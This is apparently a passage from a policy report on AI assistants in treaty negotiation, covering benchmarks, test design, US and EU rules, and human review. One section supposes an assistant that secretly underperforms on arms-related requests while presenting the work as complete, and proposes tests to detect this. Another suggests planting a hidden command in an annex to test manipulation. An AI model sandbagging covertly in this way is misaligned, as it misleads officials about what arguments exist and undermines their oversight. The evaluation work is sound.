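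*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,170 trade disputes that governments raised at the World Trade Organization between 1995 and 2026, often over many meetings. Six models read the minutes and tried to identify the products at issue, name the responding country when its name was hidden, and write that country's final statement.

The product test is the most relevant to treaty text, because tariff annexes use the same international product codes. The best model overall, GLM-5.2, found 71% of the correct product categories, and 61% of the categories it listed were correct. An annex drafted with that accuracy would leave out products the parties had discussed and add others they had not.

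The models named the responding country correctly in 81% to 93% of cases even when every country's name was hidden. They were 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate for Western countries. Banerjee and Dasgupta conclude that the models worked from the substance of the dispute. Some of the accuracy could also come from memory, since the minutes are public and the models may have seen them in training, which would not be true of a confidential draft.

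The final statements were fluent and suitably diplomatic but shared little specific content with what the countries actually said. Five of the six models produced better statements when they had access to the earlier meetings. A delegation could use such a statement to practise its reply but should not rely on it to predict what text the other side will accept.

None of these studies measured the translation of treaties or the accuracy of citations to them. A ministry can build a translation test from past mistakes, such as South Korea's 187 translation errors. The ministry could give the tool the faulty Korean text with the English, then count how many errors it finds and how many correct sentences it flags. The corrected version is public, so the answers may be in a model's training data, and a fairer test would add newly planted errors. For citations, software can confirm that a treaty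 and article exist by looking them up in an official collection, but a lawyer still has to read the article to see whether it supports the point.

### Declaring AI drafting and sharing a checker

Parties could agree to declare which parts of a draft came from a model. The other side would then know where to look for invented references or for omissions hidden by polished wording. This would help less as more delegations use models for all their drafting, and nobody could verify a party's claim that it hadn't used one. Naming the model would also help a counterpart who wanted to run a copy of it.

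A declaration could shift some of the legal risk from the state that used the model to the state that trusted the result. Article 48 denies relief to a state that had warning of a possible error. If the fishing state announces that a model compiled the annex on fish stocks, and the coastal state signs without checking it, the coastal state may find it harder to plead error later.

A duty to declare changes would be more useful. Each delegation would send every new draft with a complete comparison against the last shared version, whether a person or a model had made the edits. The other side could verify the comparison with its own software, and a stray "should" would show up without anyone having to disclose how it got there.

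The parties might also share a checking tool. Small delegations would gain the most, and both sides would work from the same list of broken references and wrong totals. But if both sides rely on the same model, they will miss the same errors, which is the 89% case in the table. Whoever runs the tool could also see what each delegation asks. The parties could sensibly share the software for comparisons, references and arithmetic, with each side running its own copy, and do the legal reading separately.

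Two delegations with opposing interests can check the text independently, but each has a reason to keep quiet about an error in its favour. Suppose five of the ten errors favour each side, and each delegation reports only those that hurt it. Every error then has just one checker who would report it, so the chance that at least one survives goes back up to 89%, however different the two sides' tools are. It is doubtful that silence alone would count as fraud under Article 49. Before legal review begins, the parties can agree to report every discrepancy they find, whichever side it favours. Neither could fully enforce this promise, but a state that expects to need corrections itself has some reason to keep it.

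## Rules and tests before an assistant joins a delegation

Checking a draft treaty can catch an assistant's mistakes in that text. Before the talks begin, a ministry also has to decide whether the assistant is good enough to use at all, and there is little published research to help it decide.

### Twelve papers out of 79,954

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) set out to measure how much research tests AI on foreign policy. They screened 79,954 records from January 2018 to April 2026, drawn from AI conferences, work on AI governance, and research on subjects close to foreign policy. Software searched the titles and abstracts for relevant terms and found 870 candidates. To check for misses, the researchers added 500 records that the search had rejected, and they had GPT-5.5 classify all 1,370.

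Of the 413 records the model accepted, 310 concerned cyber or information operations and 85 dealt with negotiation in general. Only 14 were about the conduct of foreign policy, and the researchers kept 12 after a manual check. Five of these evaluate AI on real-world subjects, including the wargames of Rivera and Lamparth. The other seven use strategy games, six of them Diplomacy. Judging by their titles, none of the 12 tests AI on reviewing treaty text.

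The true number is probably higher, because the 12 do not include CSIS's 2025 benchmark of 400 crisis scenarios, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in their paper. The researchers found no missed foreign-policy paper among the 500 rejected records they checked, but that result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 470 papers in the records nobody checked. That many is unlikely, because the search found all 17 papers the researchers used to test it.

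They also acknowledge that they relied on titles and abstracts, and that governments or suppliers may run classified evaluations. The gap may therefore be smaller in practice than public research suggests. But tests that another government keeps secret don't help a small ministry.

### Why negotiation resists testing

Pozniak and Sania argue that foreign policy is hard to describe in a form that a test can use. A program can list every legal move in Diplomacy, but treaty negotiators can invent a new package or change the rules they work under. The right answer is also hard to establish, because governments hide what they want and nobody can observe the outcome of a choice they did not make. If the coastal state licenses 50,000 tonnes on an assistant's advice, it cannot rerun the talks to learn whether the fishing state would have settled for 45,000.

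Even with that knowledge, officials might disagree about whether the advice was good. A government may want security, income and support at home from the same treaty, and how much each one counts is a political choice. If an evaluation combines these goals into one score, its designers make that choice for the government.

Secrecy makes matters worse. Ministries do not want to reveal which tasks they give to AI, and suppliers have commercial reasons not to disclose failures. Test results also go out of date when a supplier updates its model, and become unreliable when test questions leak into training data.

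### A test for reviewing draft language

Pozniak and Sania want to test models on bounded tasks rather than ask whether a model is good at diplomacy. Their examples are mapping the parties' interests, detecting signs of escalation, generating policy options, reviewing draft language and tracking compliance. For each task, the evaluator should define the output, the role of the person using it and the scoring rule. The rule should separate what can be scored directly from what experts must judge and what the test cannot settle.

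For draft language, they suggest checking how the model handles ambiguity and whether it cites sources faithfully, keeps track of obligations and flags text for human review when it should. They do not provide a finished test, but a ministry could build one from invented fisheries treaties.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Material | 20 drafts containing 100 planted errors, with earlier versions, negotiating instructions and notes on 40 phrases left vague on purpose |
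| Output | A list of faulty clauses, each with the exact words, the problem and the supporting passage, plus a list of articles not checked |
| Human role | A treaty lawyer reads the draft first, then accepts or rejects each flag |
| Scored by software | Planted errors found, false flags, and quotations that match their source |
| Scored by experts | Whether each flag describes the legal effect correctly |
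| Not scored | Whether a compromise is wise, or how a tribunal would read it |
| Passing rule | The lawyer finds more errors with the assistant than without it, every quotation is genuine, and every deliberate compromise survives |

Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Suppose two lawyers each review half of the drafts with the assistant and half without it, with the following results.

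| | Planted errors found, of 100 | Deliberate compromises treated as errors, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers alone | 60 | 2 |
| Assistant alone | 80 | 24 |
| Lawyers with the assistant | 72 | 5 |

In this example, the assistant helps the lawyers find 12 more errors. It found 80 by itself, however, so they must have rejected at least eight of its correct flags. The assistant fails because the lawyers let five compromises be treated as errors. A supplier that advertised only the 80% would hide both problems. Evidence from other fields suggests that people working with AI often fall short in this way. fp21's newsletter article *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, although they outperformed the average person.

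The test also needs enough errors of the most dangerous kinds. If 20 of the 100 are lost obligations, such as "shall" changed to "should", and the assistant finds all 20, its true miss rate for lost obligations could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 100 such errors and no misses, the upper limit is 3%.

*AI for Diplomats*, a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends checking how performance changes across languages and whether an adversary can manipulate the system. The ministry could therefore repeat the test with French drafts and hide a command in one of the annexes. It should keep the drafts private and run the test again whenever the model changes.

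An assistant can pass a separate test for each task and still produce a poor result when officials combine the tasks. An assistant that performs each of the five tasks correctly 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time, if its errors are independent. Pozniak and Sania leave the combining to people, who would have to notice that a flaw in the first map of interests has affected everything built on it.

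Some critics may object to any benchmark for foreign policy, because benchmarks can make a contested political judgement look like a technical one. Pozniak and Sania accept this objection for tests of diplomacy as a whole. The objection is weaker against a test of whether Article 12 refers to the right obligation. Pozniak and Sania also warn that better tests could improve systems that governments use for coercion or deception.

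### When the purpose of a task changes the work

An assistant could pass a test on routine drafts and then, without saying so, do worse work on a delegation's real requests, such as arguments against stricter inspections or wording that keeps a particular weapon legal. If it wrote a weak brief instead of openly refusing, officials might believe that no better arguments existed.

A ministry can test whether an assistant performs worse on some subjects by giving it the same job with different stated purposes. For example, it could plant the same contradictions in pairs of drafts with the same structure, one on fishing and one on arms exports. If the assistant's true detection rates were 80% for fishing and 70% for arms, a simple comparison would need about 290 planted contradictions on each subject to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller test could still detect a larger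 gap.

The list of unchecked articles in the draft-review test helps here too. The scoring should rate an open refusal above incomplete work presented as complete, because an official who knows about the refusal can give the job to someone else.

### Rules for American diplomats

The US government already recognises the risk of undisclosed inaction. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies use AI, includes an application that "silently declines to take an action" among the risks in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

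OMB's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, train its operators and monitor its performance. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that cannot inspect the model itself can prompt it and study its output, as in the draft-language test.

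OMB classifies AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health, critical infrastructure and "strategic assets or resources", but diplomacy is not a separate category. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes determining promotions but does not mention recommending a fishing quota.

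Of the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, translation is the closest to what an assistant would do for a delegation. The presumption applies "when responses are legally binding" or when the translation is used in an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision, provided that the output is a principal basis for the decision. A department might argue that a diplomat's judgement was the real basis, but OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

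OMB's rules do not apply to AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System". NIST's *national security system* gives the legal definition, which includes systems protected at all times for information classified "in the interest of national defense or foreign policy". An assistant on a system that holds a classified mandate is therefore outside the rules. StateChat, which is not for classified information, appears to be covered by them.

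| Use | Likely position under OMB's rules |
|---|---|
| StateChat summarises public submissions | Covered, but probably not high-impact |
| An unclassified tool translates an offer, and the delegation acts on the translation | Presumed high-impact if the translation is a principal basis for the decision |
| A delegation tries an unclassified high-impact tool at a single conference | Possibly exempt from the minimum safeguards as a pilot |
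| An assistant runs on a classified system that holds the mandate | Outside the rules |

OMB's pilot exemption covers programmes of limited scale and duration that the agency's chief AI officer approves, and requires the usual safeguards only "where practicable". A pilot at a two-week conference could qualify even if the resulting treaty lasted for decades. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must generally publish a summary of the waiver.

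When OMB consulted on the previous version of the rules, commenters said the exclusion for national security systems was defined too broadly and worried that agencies could use the definition to exempt systems (OMB, 2024).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) now covers classified systems. President Trump addressed it to the Secretary of State, among others, and it applies to agencies that "develop, deploy, or use national security systems". It requires AI to be reliable and controllable. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change a system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, a protection that would benefit a delegation during talks.

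The memorandum required a detailed policy on AI in national security systems by early September 2026, consistent with OMB's rules "to the extent appropriate". No public version appears to exist, and part of the guidance is classified, so the public cannot tell whether an assistant that handles the most sensitive negotiating positions has to pass tests like those for other high-impact systems.

Observers disagree about whether US policy on AI is becoming more cautious. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises the White House in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* for replacing a framework that had concrete safeguards and prohibited some uses. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June 2026 directives as more cautious than the initially permissive policy. EPIC has the stronger case on what agencies must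 do, at least until the government publishes the new requirements.

### European law and ministries' own policies

The European Union's AI Act (2024) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An assistant used only to prepare for nuclear arms talks could qualify, but one that a ministry uses for fisheries talks, or for both, would not.

Even if the Act covered a negotiation assistant, it would impose few duties, because its list of high-risk uses includes employment, law enforcement, migration and the courts, but not treaty negotiation. The Act also excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law", so it is arguable whether it applies to parts of a member state's own foreign policy. Fisheries agreements fall more clearly within its scope, because the EU negotiates them itself.

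The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI (2024) covers government systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States that join need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of their national security interests", and matters of national defence are outside its scope. The convention might apply to an assistant that helps draft an extradition treaty, because the assistant could affect the rights of the people the treaty covers. The case for applying it to a tool that only compares fishing quotas would be much weaker.

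Neither the American nor the European rules specify how accurate a delegation's assistant must be at negotiation, so ministries have to set that standard themselves. The German Foreign Office has published principles in its AI charter, and the US State Department a playbook on introducing generative AI. According to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), the playbook advises agencies to set up governance first, begin with small pilots and define when testing ends. It also recommends measuring impact through surveys and focus groups, which can show whether staff like a tool but not how many legal errors they missed while using it.

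### Faster adoption or more caution

In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a Belfer Center report, former diplomat Slunkin (2025) wants the State Department to move quickly. The report recommends a secure department-wide platform and a board with members from several bureaus. The board would audit every major model upgrade for bias, efficiency, leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Such audits would have been useful when StateChat's underlying model changed from Claude to GPT-4.1.

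Slunkin also proposes a laboratory that would train models on past negotiations, treaties, cables and foreign leaders' statements to simulate talks. A simulation might eventually give diplomats an estimate that mentioning an old treaty and offering certain concessions raises the chance of a deal by 34%. Such an estimate would be very hard to check, because the laboratory could count how often its simulated counterparts agreed but could not run the real negotiation with and without the concessions.

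Some government users may already be using language models without enough evidence that they help. Slunkin reports that Ukrainian officials and unofficial mediators tested CSIS's peace-agreement tool in late 2024, but gives no measurement of whether it improved their decisions.

The fp21 article, written by a member of The Foreign Service Journal's editorial board, argues that diplomats should be more careful with language models. It says foreign policy is harder for these models than customer service because it is complex, changes constantly and often has no right answer. Some of the article's evidence is dated, including citation tests on models that developers have since replaced. Its point that people are poor judges of their own productivity has held up better. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The State Department's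 estimate of the time StateChat saves also relies on users' own judgment, so it has the same weakness.

Slunkin wants to begin with consular work, where rules are clear and records plentiful. He and his critic both see a continuing need for trained people, but they differ on what to do while the evidence is incomplete. A ministry could quickly deploy an assistant to search public documents, where officials can check the answer, and wait for test results before using it to recommend concessions, even if it had succeeded in processing passport applications.

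### What a human decision requires

Almost every proposal for using AI in diplomacy leaves the final decision to a person. This protects a delegation only if that person could realistically decide differently, rather than just sign the assistant's output.

The official has to see the evidence as well as the recommendation. For a change to treaty text, the evidence includes the old and new wording, the source the assistant relied on, the relevant instructions and a list of anything it did not check. The official should also know whether the model has changed since its last test.

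The official also needs time. Suppose the assistant proposes 60 changes two hours before a conference closes, and a lawyer needs five minutes to check each one. The lawyer can check only 24 of them. If three of the 60 are dangerous and the lawyer checks the changes in random order, the chance of reaching all three is 6%. Checking changes to obligations first would improve the odds, but the delegation should still hold back any change that nobody has read.

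People can become less careful about checking a system's work after it has performed well, a tendency called automation bias. At a 2026 panel covered by Digital Watch, Robyn Scott, who runs the government training company Apolitical, warned that people may be "sleeping at the wheel" once a system becomes accurate enough to seem trustworthy. She presented a survey of 5,000 public servants in which only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks for AI. Ministries can counter automation bias by occasionally planting an error in a practice draft and measuring how often the responsible official stops it.

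Finally, the official has to be able to reject the assistant's draft. The delegation needs someone who can do the work without the assistant, because otherwise rejecting a draft late at night may leave it with none. It also needs a rule that an unsigned change does not go into the text.

Slunkin recommends that promotion depend partly on AI literacy and the successful use of AI tools, which could weaken this freedom. If managers measured success by how much of the assistant's output an officer accepted, a lawyer who rejected ten bad clauses would look worse than one who accepted them. A ministry that adopts the recommendation should also give officers credit for well-founded refusals.
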